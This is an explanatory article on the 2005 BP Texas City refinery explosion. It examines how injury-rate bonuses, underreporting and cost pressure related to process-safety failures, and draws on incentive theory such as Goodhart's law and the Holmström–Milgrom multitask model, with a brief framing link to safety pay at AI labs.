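# Bonuses tied to safety metrics, from BP's Texas City refinery to AI labs

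## What happened at Texas City in 2005?

Many companies that run hazardous plants tie part of their bonuses to a safety metric, a number used to judge how safe an organisation, a plant or a machine is. They expect staff to take more care if their pay depends on it. BP, the British oil company, had such a scheme at its refinery in Texas City, 30 miles from Houston. For 2003 and 2004, the scheme measured safety only by the rate at which workers got hurt. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people. Engineers and regulators have argued since then about what companies should measure instead. The same argument now applies to frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some people want to pay the labs' staff for measurable safety.

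### The accident

The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. BP acquired the refinery, the third largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. In March 2005, after a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. The unit included a 170-foot-tall distillation tower, which separated lighter liquids from heavier ones.

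The start-up procedure required the operators to drain liquid from the bottom of the tower while they pumped more in. That morning the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve shut. He believed he had been told to send nothing to storage, and crews also liked to run the tower fuller than the procedure allowed, because too low a level could trip the furnace and stop the start-up. Liquid went in for more than three hours. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower, and it was faulty. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control-room reading was 7.9 feet and falling. A back-up alarm never sounded, and the glass for checking the level by eye had been covered in grime for several years. Supervisors already knew that the gauge needed repair, but they had put the job off until after the start-up because the maintenance schedule left too little time.

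As the furnace heated the tower, the liquid expanded, and at 1:14 p.m. it spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside to relief valves 148 feet below. The weight of the liquid in the pipe helped force three valves open for six minutes. About 51,900 gallons poured through them towards a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching releases, whose 113-foot stack vented into the open air. In 2002 BP engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. The drum overflowed, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack and evaporated on the way down. An idling diesel pickup truck 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the vapour, which exploded at 1:20 p.m.

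All 15 people killed were contractors in or around office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. None of them was involved in the start-up. The safety engineer Michael Broadribb explained in *Lessons from Texas City* (2006) that the trailers served a turnaround (a planned shutdown for maintenance) on a neighbouring unit, the Ultracracker. The CSB counted 180 injured, 66 of them badly enough to need medical treatment, lighter duties or time off work. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the accident, wrote of "more than 170". The CSB had also given a figure of 170 at a public meeting during its investigation, so the panel's figure probably reflects an early count.

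Shortly before the explosion, BP gave the contractors a lunch to celebrate their safety record. Charles Ramirez, a safety supervisor with one of the contracting firms, attended and later complained that nobody had warned him that the unit next door was about to start up, according to ISHN's *Fatal BP blast* (2005), a trade magazine report. The workers had only just returned to their trailers from the lunch, which honoured their record on personal injuries, according to a 2012 CSB statement carried by Insurance Journal. The crew may well have earned the praise for avoiding injuries in their own work, but the danger to them came from a tower that other people were operating.

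### Personal safety and process safety

Safety specialists distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from injuries such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions in equipment that handles hazardous materials. A refinery improves personal safety by requiring harnesses on scaffolding, and process safety by inspecting pipes for corrosion or repairing level gauges. The tower's broken gauge was a process safety failure whether or not anyone got hurt.

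The CSB counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. A release that drifts away without igniting is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and it gives a refinery the chance to learn about a hazard before an explosion. The refinery's owners investigated at most two of the eight releases as safety incidents. The tower was also often overfilled, with the liquid rising above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of its start-ups over the previous five years.

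A lagging indicator of safety measures failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks. A leading indicator measures whether the safeguards are working, for instance the share of equipment inspections that a refinery finishes on time. The problem with the injury rate at Texas City was that it counted the wrong failures, so the common view that lagging indicators were to blame for the disaster is only half right. The number of leaks and spills is also a lagging indicator, and its 52 percent rise, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, was a fair warning.

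### How the injury rate works

The measure that BP watched was the recordable injury rate, which US employers calculate from the injuries and illnesses that the law requires them to log:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 2,000 hours each. The rate is therefore the number of cases per 100 full-time workers, so small and large sites can be compared.

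A hypothetical refinery has 1,800 full-time workers, who together work 3.6 million hours a year. If it logs 9 cases, the rate is 9 × 200,000 ÷ 3,600,000, or 0.50. Deciding that one of those cases, such as a sprained wrist, doesn't belong on the log lowers the year's rate by a ninth, to 0.44. The fewer cases a site has, the larger the percentage change from leaving one out.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, leaves deaths out of its version of the rate. The CSB describes BP's practice inconsistently. In one footnote it wrote that BP's own calculation included deaths and counted each the same as an injury; in another it described the measure in the Texas City bonus scheme as the OSHA rate, which excludes deaths. By either description, a death raised the rate no more than a minor injury did.

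### Why a good rate can go with a rising risk of explosion

Injury rates can miss a growing risk of explosion partly because explosions are rare. If neglect raises a refinery's chance of a major explosion from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 20, there is still no explosion in 19 years out of 20, and the injury log shows no change. Falls and cuts happen often enough for managers to learn something from a yearly rate. The rate also leaves out leaks and fires that hurt nobody. In March 2004, a furnace pipe burst at Texas City, and the fire did $30 million of damage but killed no one.

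Preventing the two kinds of harm also takes different work. In 2004 Texas City spent heavily on a programme in which staff watched one another at work and reported unsafe behaviour, and they made 48,000 observations that year. The programme did not normally cover the condition of equipment or the decisions of management. A manager who postpones a pipe inspection saves money this year without causing minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

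Ramirez, the contractors' safety supervisor, held the opposite view, a common one, that preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. There is some truth in this, because staff who ignore rules about harnesses may also ignore rules about start-ups, and the CSB found that people at Texas City ticked off safety checks they had not done. But the argument holds only if the same habits cause both kinds of accident, and better habits among workers would not have repaired a gauge that supervisors had decided to fix later.

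In July 2004 Texas City's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had a "best ever" recordable injury rate. A month later the site's process safety manager reported that Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of the losses from process safety failures across all BP's refineries that year. On 15 March 2005 the site's safety plan contained a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

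The strongest evidence that the injury rate misled people comes from BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, who stated that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. This is one executive's account, and others may have had other reasons, but if it is right, a good rate helped stop BP from acting on warnings it already had. Other companies also trusted such figures. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a U.S. Chemical Safety Board digest from March 2025, recalls that companies at the time typically judged their safety by slips, trips and falls. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew its attention away from plants like Texas City.

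### The two inquiries

The CSB looked for the root causes of the accident, both technical and organisational. It modelled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, whose members had argued that investigators go wrong when they stop at the broken part and the person nearest to it. CSB staff conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and traced the causes to BP's management in London and to OSHA. The CSB published its report in March 2007.

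The other inquiry began in August 2005, when the CSB urged BP to commission independent experts to examine its safety culture. BP appointed eleven people, usually called the Baker Panel after their chair, James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The members included a union official who monitored refinery safety, engineers from the chemical industry and Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the safety of complex systems. The Panel reviewed all five of BP's US refineries, at Texas City, Whiting, Carson, Cherry Point and Toledo, through site visits, interviews, technical reviews and a survey of the workforce. Its charter did not allow it to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event" and left the root causes of the accident to the CSB.

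These terms limit what each report can show. The Baker Panel did most of its assessing in 2006, after BP had begun to make changes, and it measured the company against best practice, not the law. It was not looking for the causes of the explosion, so its failure to name something as a cause is not evidence either way. The CSB is the source to use for claims about why the tower overflowed. The Panel's work is better evidence on whether the problems were limited to Texas City, and it found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries. The two inquiries agree on the injury rate. The Panel concluded that BP had read improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, and that this gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

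### What Grangemouth had already taught BP

In 2000, BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious process failures. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, investigated and, in a 2003 report, called for specific measures of major hazards because personal injury figures are a poor guide to them.

Some of BP's own engineers said the same. In 2004 three of its senior process safety specialists, including Broadribb and the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. They wrote that preventing major accidents requires a specific focus on process safety beyond ordinary safety management, and that traditional measures such as days away from work are not a good indicator of process safety. BP had also concluded that cost targets played a part at Grangemouth. Its performance contracts, which set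 yearly weighted targets that affected managers' pay, had reinforced a focus on short-term savings, and staff under pressure over costs had eventually stopped asking the right questions.

A year before the explosion, the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City had put their name to a published account of why the site's main safety figure was the wrong one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many people above that level, including executives, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth. BP's leaders had passed those lessons on to the refineries without making sure anyone acted on them, and the safety targets in managers' contracts were still deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents.

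## Did the bonuses make people hide incidents?

BP's bonus scheme at the Texas City refinery, the Variable Pay Plan (VPP), rewarded a low recordable injury rate, which workers could lower by not reporting their injuries. This makes it reasonable to think, as a common account of the explosion does, that the bonuses had taught people to hide accidents. But that account doesn't distinguish injuries, which counted towards the rate, from near misses and abnormal operation, such as running a tower too full, which didn't.

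Investigators documented many near misses and abnormal operations that nobody reported properly. But neither the U.S. Chemical Safety Board nor the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel documented a case of someone hiding an injury for a bonus.

### What went unreported

The eight earlier releases from the blowdown stack are the clearest case. Two of them led to fires. The other six formed flammable vapour clouds at or near ground level that a spark could have ignited. The CSB found that three of the eight appear in no BP database. Staff entered the other five as environmental releases.

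So people did report most of these events, but as pollution. BP asked its refineries to count oil spills of more than one barrel and chemical releases large enough that the refinery had to tell a local agency, and it filed the spill figures under environmental performance. Vapour that disperses unburnt causes only minor pollution, and BP had no equivalent measure for releases as signs that a fire or explosion could happen.

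One of the eight incidents happened in February 1994, five years before BP took over the refinery from Amoco. Operators overfilled a different tower on the same unit, relief valves opened and a large amount of vapour came out of the stack. As in 2005, a faulty gauge misled them while liquid went in and none came out. They wrote an incident report, but the refinery still did not learn from the incident. BP's bonus scheme cannot explain how Amoco handled that report.

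Abnormal operation went unreported for a different reason. In nearly half of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid stayed above the range of the gauge for more than an hour. Operators did not report this, but it is hard to call the overfilling hidden, because the readings were in the refinery's own computer history, which managers did not look at. BP also had a program that recorded each time a unit went outside its set limits and was supposed to alert managers. But nobody had set an upper limit for the level in this tower, and nobody had ever activated the alerts. Refinery managers nonetheless described the program to BP's executives as an important control on risk.

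The Baker Panel found signs of the same trouble at all five US refineries. It compared each refinery's reported near misses with its major incidents, which BP defined to include deaths, multiple serious injuries and large losses. Safety engineers expect many near misses for each serious accident. Between 2000 and 2005, Cherry Point reported 1,770 near misses for every major incident, Texas City 541, Whiting 169, Toledo 48 and Carson 36. The Panel thought this spread was implausibly wide and doubted that Cherry Point really had "more than 35 times the near misses" of Carson or Toledo.

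That comparison confuses the ratios with the counts. Cherry Point reported about eight times as many near misses a year as Carson and six times as many as Toledo, and its ratio is so high because it had only one major incident in six years. The Panel's suspicion still looks right. Carson reported about three near misses a month, which is very few for a refinery. In 2005 Toledo reported only 107 near misses of all kinds, though it had 99 leaks and spills that year.

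The figures for what BP called high-potential incidents, events that would most probably have ended as major incidents, are harder to explain away. One would expect these to outnumber major incidents, but Texas City reported five in six years, against 14 major incidents. Whiting reported none from 2000 to 2002, when it had ten major incidents.

Information was also lost on its way to the top of BP. The refining business sent the group's chief executive a summary of its risks for 2004 that described real progress on safety but left out three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City. The refinery's managers had not hidden the deaths from their superiors, and in October 2004 they had shown the head of refining and marketing photographs of the dead. The information was lost as staff merged each refinery's report into a larger one, and BP's rules did not require the refining business to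 report any explicit measure of process safety.

There is much less evidence about whether people hid injuries. Late in 2004 Telos, a consulting firm that studies safety culture, surveyed 1,080 people at the refinery and interviewed 112. Many said they felt blamed when they were hurt, and that investigators were too quick to settle on operator error. That gave them a reason not to report injuries, but it is not evidence that anyone hid one. Neither inquiry published a comparison of the injury log with clinic records or insurance claims, which is how researchers usually find unreported injuries. The refinery had just expanded its programme of safety observations, so the "best ever" injury rate of 2004 may reflect fewer injuries. It may also reflect fewer entries in the log, and the two reports do not contain enough information to tell which.

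The closest thing in the record to a falsely favorable number concerns training. A 2004 audit found that only 25 percent of operators in the unit that later exploded received a yearly appraisal, but the 2003 and 2004 performance records of the person responsible for those appraisals put the figure at 100 percent. The CSB mentioned this in a footnote and did not say who supplied the 100 percent figure or whether any pay depended on it. Hourly workers also told the Baker Panel that some supervisors had taken computer-based training tests for their workers. Both cases suggest that people at Texas City sometimes made records look better than the facts, though neither involves an injury.

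### The case against the bonuses

The best evidence against the bonuses comes from an internal BP team, which included the refinery's maintenance manager and investigated why the furnace pipe burst in March 2004. An inspector had recommended in 2003 that the pipe be examined, but nobody did it. Towards the end of a maintenance shutdown, staff found that the pipe wall was thinning, and the refinery started the unit up without repairing the pipe. The team concluded that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes" and added that "bad news is not encouraged".

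This is some evidence that the injury-rate bonus was to blame, but it is weaker than it seems. The team wrote "may", and the CSB's account does not record which incentives the team meant. The team described pressure from deadlines and money, finding "intimidation to meet schedule and budget" when the discovery of the thin pipe conflicted with the start-up date. Half of the VPP bonus depended on cost and a tenth on injuries, so if pay did play a part, the cost half is the more likely cause.

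Some hourly workers made much the same complaint to the Baker Panel. They believed that BP rewarded and punished front-line supervisors according to their units' commercial results, and that this led supervisors to ignore safety problems. Such a supervisor has a reason to dislike near-miss reports, because a report can lead to an investigation, a repair and a lost day of production. Pay could plausibly suppress bad news in this way even if it were not tied to the injury rate.

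An injury-rate bonus gives people a reason to hide injuries, but no direct reason to hide a vapour cloud or an overfilled tower, because neither affects the rate unless someone gets hurt. The usual account of Texas City therefore combines a motive for hiding injuries with evidence about other kinds of events.

The trend in near-miss reports also does not fit the idea that the bonuses made people hide incidents. Texas City reported 701 near misses in 2002, 1,292 in 2003 and 1,801 in 2004, when the injury rate was the only safety measure in the bonus. Some of the increase probably reflects worse conditions, since leaks and spills were rising too. Even so, such a large increase would be odd if the bonus had strongly discouraged near-miss reports.

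### Fear, blame and reports that led nowhere

There is much more evidence that people kept quiet because they expected trouble, or because they expected nothing to happen.

In mid-2004, after a review found that staff were not always following safety rules, the head of the refinery introduced a disciplinary policy called "Just Culture". Safety researchers use that phrase to mean that managers protect people who report errors and punish only reckless behaviour. BP's policy did exempt genuine mistakes, but the head of the refinery also announced that he was stepping up punishment to create a "culture of discipline". In January 2005 the site's maintenance manager wrote that the refinery still had some way to go to get away from a "punitive culture". The safety plan of 15 March 2005 listed among its main risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". BP's own staff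 therefore gave fear of consequences, rather than pay, as the reason incidents were going unreported.

Workers who did report often saw nothing come of it. By the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33 percent of the fixes that its process safety investigations had called for. Telos heard many stories of people who pointed out a dangerous condition and were told that the fix would have to wait because "the unit cannot come down now". Some of the refinery's managers told the Baker Panel that workers had stopped raising concerns because they believed nothing they said mattered.

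The Panel's staff heard similar things from hourly workers at Texas City and Toledo, and to a lesser extent at Whiting. Some said that people who raised concerns got a reputation as troublemakers and ended up with less attractive work. BP had a confidential telephone line for complaints, run by an outside company. Most of the hourly workers had never heard of it, and others did not believe it was anonymous. The line received two process safety concerns from all five refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006.

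In May 2006 the Panel also surveyed the workforce. It asked the same questions at every refinery, so the answers allow a rough test of the rival explanations. The percentages below come from that survey. The near-miss figures are yearly averages of the data BP supplied for 2000 to 2005, with some early years missing.

| Refinery | Employees who said the culture encouraged raising process safety concerns | Operators who denied that managers cared more about fixing hazards than about blame or discipline | Operators who said workers didn't bother to report minor process incidents | Near misses reported per year |
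|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 95% | 7% | 18% | 295 |
| Whiting | 87% | 25% | 37% | 507 |
| Carson | 86% | 16% | 35% | 36 |
| Texas City | 72% | 46% | 47% | 1,263 |
| Toledo | 67% | 50% | 44% | 48 |

About half of the operators at Texas City and Toledo thought that managers' first concern was assigning blame. Operators at those two refineries were also the most likely to think that their colleagues left small incidents unreported. Few operators at Cherry Point thought either.

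BP's safety targets hardly varied between refineries. Through 2005 the business plans of all five refineries contained the same two safety measures, the recordable injury rate and the rate of injuries that cost days off work. The Panel found no process safety targets in the refining managers' performance contracts or in the bonus schemes. Shared targets cannot explain why staff spoke up at Cherry Point but not at Toledo. They might still have reduced reporting at all five refineries, which a comparison between them could not detect.

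The contractors' answers also suggest that pay was not the main cause. At every refinery, between 56 and 61 percent of them said that workers didn't bother to report minor incidents. They worked for other companies, so BP's bonus plan probably did not cover them. But they may have had other reasons not to report, since a contractor who brings bad news is easier to replace than an employee.

But fear cannot be the only reason people didn't report incidents. At Carson, almost everyone interviewed said they felt comfortable reporting them, and many credited a former manager who had made it clear after three serious accidents in 1998 that nobody would suffer for reporting. Yet Carson reported the fewest near misses of the five refineries, and 57 percent of its maintenance workers said people didn't bother to report minor ones. Trust in managers evidently does little to increase reporting if people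 don't recognise near misses.

The Panel concluded that BP's process safety system "likely results in under reporting" at all five refineries, and its first reason was that workers did not always recognise incidents. Someone who does not know why a limit exists will not see that going past it was a close call. BP's own investigators found that Texas City staff regarded small fires as a "fact of life", and an employee at Toledo described a fire in an email as a "non-event". The Panel's other reasons were the lack of trust and a clumsy computer system for reporting. It did not list bonuses. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because in another chapter the Panel criticised BP's bonuses at length for containing nothing about process safety.

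The survey has weaknesses as evidence. Most of the answers are opinions about what other people do, and workers who were angry with the company may have answered every question negatively, which would make blame and silence appear related. The survey also took place 14 months after the explosion. BP had dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors over the explosion, but no senior managers, which may have made people more afraid than they had been in 2004. But the plan of March 2005 and the Telos survey both came before the explosion, and they point in the same direction.

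Bonuses may also have discouraged reporting by making managers more likely to blame injured workers. According to the Telos consultants, managers at Texas City paid closer attention to individual safety because it "counted" for or against them during their time in the job. A manager whose contract includes the injury rate has a reason to be annoyed with a worker who gets hurt. If workers noticed that annoyance and kept quiet about incidents as a result, the bonus would have caused their silence even if they knew nothing about the contract. Nobody tested this at BP. The possibility is a good reason not to rule out the bonuses as a cause, but the inquiries did not find that they caused the silence.

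### What studies of other workplaces found

Research elsewhere is much better at showing that injuries go missing than at showing that bonuses are the cause.

For *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace*, Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) surveyed 98 people who did similar jobs at several sites of one industrial company. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but more than 85 percent had symptoms they attributed to their work, and 30 percent had lost time or moved to restricted duties because of them. Their reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal and managers who had not responded to earlier reports, as at Texas City. Many also thought pain was simply part of the job. The researchers concluded that managers' goal of zero reported injuries had made reporting harder. Some of the symptoms would not have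 belonged on an injury log, so the true gap between injuries and reports was smaller than these figures suggest, and a survey of 98 people at one company cannot represent industry in general.

*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with a separate record of medical claims, a firmer measure than workers' memories. In companies whose staff thought safety was a low priority, 81 percent of the injuries that should have been logged were missing. Even in companies with a good safety climate, 47 percent were missing. This supports the view that how managers treat safety affects how much gets reported, but the study did not test bonuses.

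In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the research on safety bonuses in *Workplace Safety and Health*. It distinguished rate-based schemes, which reward a low number of reported injuries, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. GAO found six studies of incentive schemes. Only two looked at the effect on reporting, and both concluded that there was none. The safety experts and industry officials GAO consulted nevertheless thought that rate-based schemes might discourage reporting.

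That opinion reached more people than the two studies did. *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*, in the trade magazine Safety+Health, reported that GAO had examined six studies and found that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting. Readers would naturally assume that the studies had shown this. The experts may well be right, since two studies are too few to settle the matter and successfully hidden injuries are hard to count. But as of 2012 the claim was based on judgment and common sense about incentives.

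GAO also surveyed manufacturers and estimated that 25 percent had a safety incentive scheme, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), a summary by an American health-care safety organisation. Some 22 percent had a rate-based scheme and 14 percent a behaviour-based one, so at least 11 percent ran both. Far more manufacturers, almost 70 percent, had demerit systems that penalised workers for unsafe behaviour, Safety+Health reported. A company trying to find out why its staff don't report incidents should probably look at its demerit system before its bonuses.

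There is also evidence that rewards can reduce injuries. Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987) studied two open-pit mines over many years in *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining*. Workers earned trading stamps, which they could exchange for goods, when they and their group avoided injuries that kept someone off work. They lost stamps if someone in the group was hurt or if they failed to report an accident. Lost-time injuries fell substantially, the improvement lasted for years, and the mines saved more on accidents than they spent on stamps.

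The mines' bonuses depended partly on injuries, so part of the fall in injuries could be underreporting. That is less likely than it would be at a refinery like Texas City, because the injuries measured were serious enough to keep someone at home, which makes them hard to hide, and the scheme penalised concealment. The study covered only two mines and provides no evidence about rare disasters.

### OSHA's rules on safety rewards

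OSHA uses employers' own injury records to choose where to inspect, so a company that leaves injuries off its log may escape an inspection.

For a long time, OSHA gave its inspectors no guidance on incentive schemes. Safety News Alert's *More OSHA guidance needed on safety incentives* reported GAO's finding that OSHA's field manual did not address them. OSHA might therefore hold up a company as a model of safety without considering whether its rewards discouraged people from reporting incidents.

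That had begun to change just before GAO published. In March 2012 OSHA sent its regional and whistleblower managers a memo on policies that discourage reporting. *OSHA Targets Safety Incentive Programs* (Maurer, 2012) noted that such policies had long worried safety professionals. Under the memo's test, withholding a prize because someone reported an injury may be illegal discrimination if the prize is large enough that losing it might dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. OSHA added that the danger may be greater where managers' bonuses depend on low reported injury rates, as they did at Texas City.

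OSHA recommended rewarding people for taking part in safety work, such as identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), the examples in its guidance were T-shirts for members of safety committees, small rewards for suggestions, and a party when the whole company had finished its safety training.

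In May 2016 OSHA turned its position into a regulation that bars employers from retaliating against workers who report an injury or illness. The agency explained that retaliation could include cancelling a bonus or a prize draw because someone had reported being hurt. Many employers took this as a ban on rewards based on injury rates.

In October 2018, under a new administration, OSHA issued a memo that softened this reading without changing the regulation. Under the memo, rate-based schemes are lawful as long as employers do not run them in a way that discourages reporting. An employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to make sure workers feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough on its own. OSHA's examples of what would help include rewards for pointing out unsafe conditions, training on the right to report,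 and some way of checking whether employees are willing to report.

That was still OSHA's position in 2025. It focuses on whether people feel free to speak, and the evidence from BP supports that focus. But the regulation has two gaps that matter for a place like Texas City. It protects the person who reports an injury but does not clearly cover a manager who loses part of a bonus because somebody else reported one. It also covers only injuries and illnesses, so an employer could comply fully even if nobody reported vapour clouds.

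## Why does paying for one measure go wrong?

OSHA's rules on rewards address the risk that a bonus will discourage reporting. But a safety bonus can do damage even if every report is honest, because it draws attention away from dangers it doesn't measure. Most of the theory behind this was developed from 1975 to 1991 by people who were thinking more about schools, armies and central banks than about refineries.

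### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr (1975) argued that organisations often reward one behaviour, A, while hoping for another, B, and then complain that their staff lack motivation. One of his examples compared American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. In the Second World War, they went home when their side had won, so they had a personal reason to win. In Vietnam, they went home at the end of their tour of duty, however the war was going, so they had a reason to stay out of danger until then. Kerr advised managers to start by finding out what their systems currently reward, and he expected the answer to surprise them.

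Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" describes Texas City well, where BP rewarded low costs and few injuries while hoping for a refinery that didn't explode. But Kerr argued mainly from examples. In an update twenty years later, he recalled adding data only after reviewers objected to the article's tone, and he wondered whether it told readers much they didn't already know. Well-chosen examples can show that badly aimed rewards exist, but not how often they cause harm or how much a better reward would help.

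Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do so. A refinery, for example, has to control its costs and stay safe. On this view, a bonus for cutting costs is defensible as long as something other than pay protects safety, such as an engineer with the power to stop a start-up. At Texas City, the maintenance schedule took priority over repairing the tower's gauge, so whatever protected safety there was too weak.

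### When a measure becomes a target

Rewarding a measure can go wrong even when it starts out as a good sign of the goal. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure money, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and usually the one the bank had relied on broke down most.

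The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Strathern about the auditing of British universities.

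Goodhart's law fits Texas City only loosely, though people often cite it to explain the explosion. Nobody has shown that BP's injury rate ever tracked the risk of an explosion, so there was no established relationship for the bonus to weaken. The law applies better to the link between recorded and real injuries, which may well have weakened once pay depended on the record.

Goodhart also noticed that the people who set a target want to say they have met it, so they may ignore others' manipulation of the result. Managers whose own contracts include the injury rate have little reason to question a good one, though there is no evidence that BP's executives knowingly accepted a false rate. A low rate also made an OSHA inspection less likely. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA had conducted only one planned process safety inspection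 at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor.

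Police forces gave him examples of both effects. Where forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, officers could do so by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which corrupted the number. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed, which corrupted the justice system itself. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the children the answers to the test, until an outside evaluator found out.

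Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He thought Chicago's census was more trustworthy than its vote counts, even though officials guarded the votes much more closely. His reason was that jobs and power depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a bonus can distort honest work, something Campbell's law does not do. They asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure results and staff would respond to a bonus. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

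The same reasoning applies to a refinery worker who puts effort t₁ into preventing injuries, which the company measures, and effort t₂ into process safety, which it doesn't. The company pays a bonus of α for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. Effort on either task makes further effort on the other harder, because the worker has less time and energy left. People also enjoy some of their work or take pride in it, so a worker on a fixed wage will still do some of both.

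The worker adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

cost of one more unit of t₁ = α

cost of one more unit of t₂ = 0

If the company raises α, the worker puts more effort into preventing injuries. This pushes the cost of one more unit of process safety above zero, so the worker cuts back on process safety until that cost is zero again. Let s be the number of units of t₂ that the worker drops for each extra unit of t₁. If a unit of t₁ is worth B₁ to the company and a unit of t₂ is worth B₂, an extra unit of t₁ gains the company only B₁ − sB₂. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, that is also the best bonus:

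α = B₁ − sB₂

Suppose an hour of injury prevention is worth $100 to the company, an hour of process safety is worth $120, and s is one half. The best bonus for injury prevention is then $100 − ½ × $120 = $40 an hour, less than half of what the work is worth. If an hour of process safety is worth $300, the formula gives −$50, which would mean charging workers for preventing injuries. That wouldn't work, because workers could avoid the charge by letting their measured results get worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that the best bonus in this situation can be zero even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

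Their full formula makes the bonus even smaller when the worker dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, as a single site's injury rate is.

The result is starker if an hour takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. An hour on injuries earns α and an hour on process safety earns nothing, so a worker who responds only to pay and effort moves every hour to injuries, however small the bonus. On a fixed wage, the same worker would work a moderate number of hours and let the manager divide them between the tasks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the fixed wage is better than any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home improvement contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to put in a contract.

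An employer who can't pay for a task can still encourage it by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. In BP's bonus plan, the strongest competing task was probably cutting costs, which counted for five times as much as injuries. If cost cutting is the measured task in the formula, s is probably large, because postponing an inspection saves money directly.

### Looking after somebody else's machinery

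Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a worker who produces goods with equipment whose condition is hard to value. If the company owns the equipment, a strong bonus for output encourages the worker to neglect maintenance, so they concluded that employees should have weak incentives or none. A contractor who owns the equipment can have strong incentives without this problem, because neglect costs the contractor money.

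As evidence, they cited fast-food chains in which franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their restaurants' sales before costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory, though franchises may differ from company restaurants in other ways that affect pay.

A refinery manager looks after equipment the company owns. The equipment's decay hardly shows in one year's results, but BP tied pay to yearly costs. A manager who cuts the inspection budget improves this year's figures and leaves the next manager with thinner pipes. Sometimes the damage appears sooner, as when the furnace pipe burst in 2004.

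The model differs from the refinery in two ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, while corrosion can take much longer. They also assumed that the company knows what the unmeasured task is worth but can't measure it. BP had counts of leaks and near misses but failed to see their importance. A company in the model would never make that mistake, so the model can't explain it.

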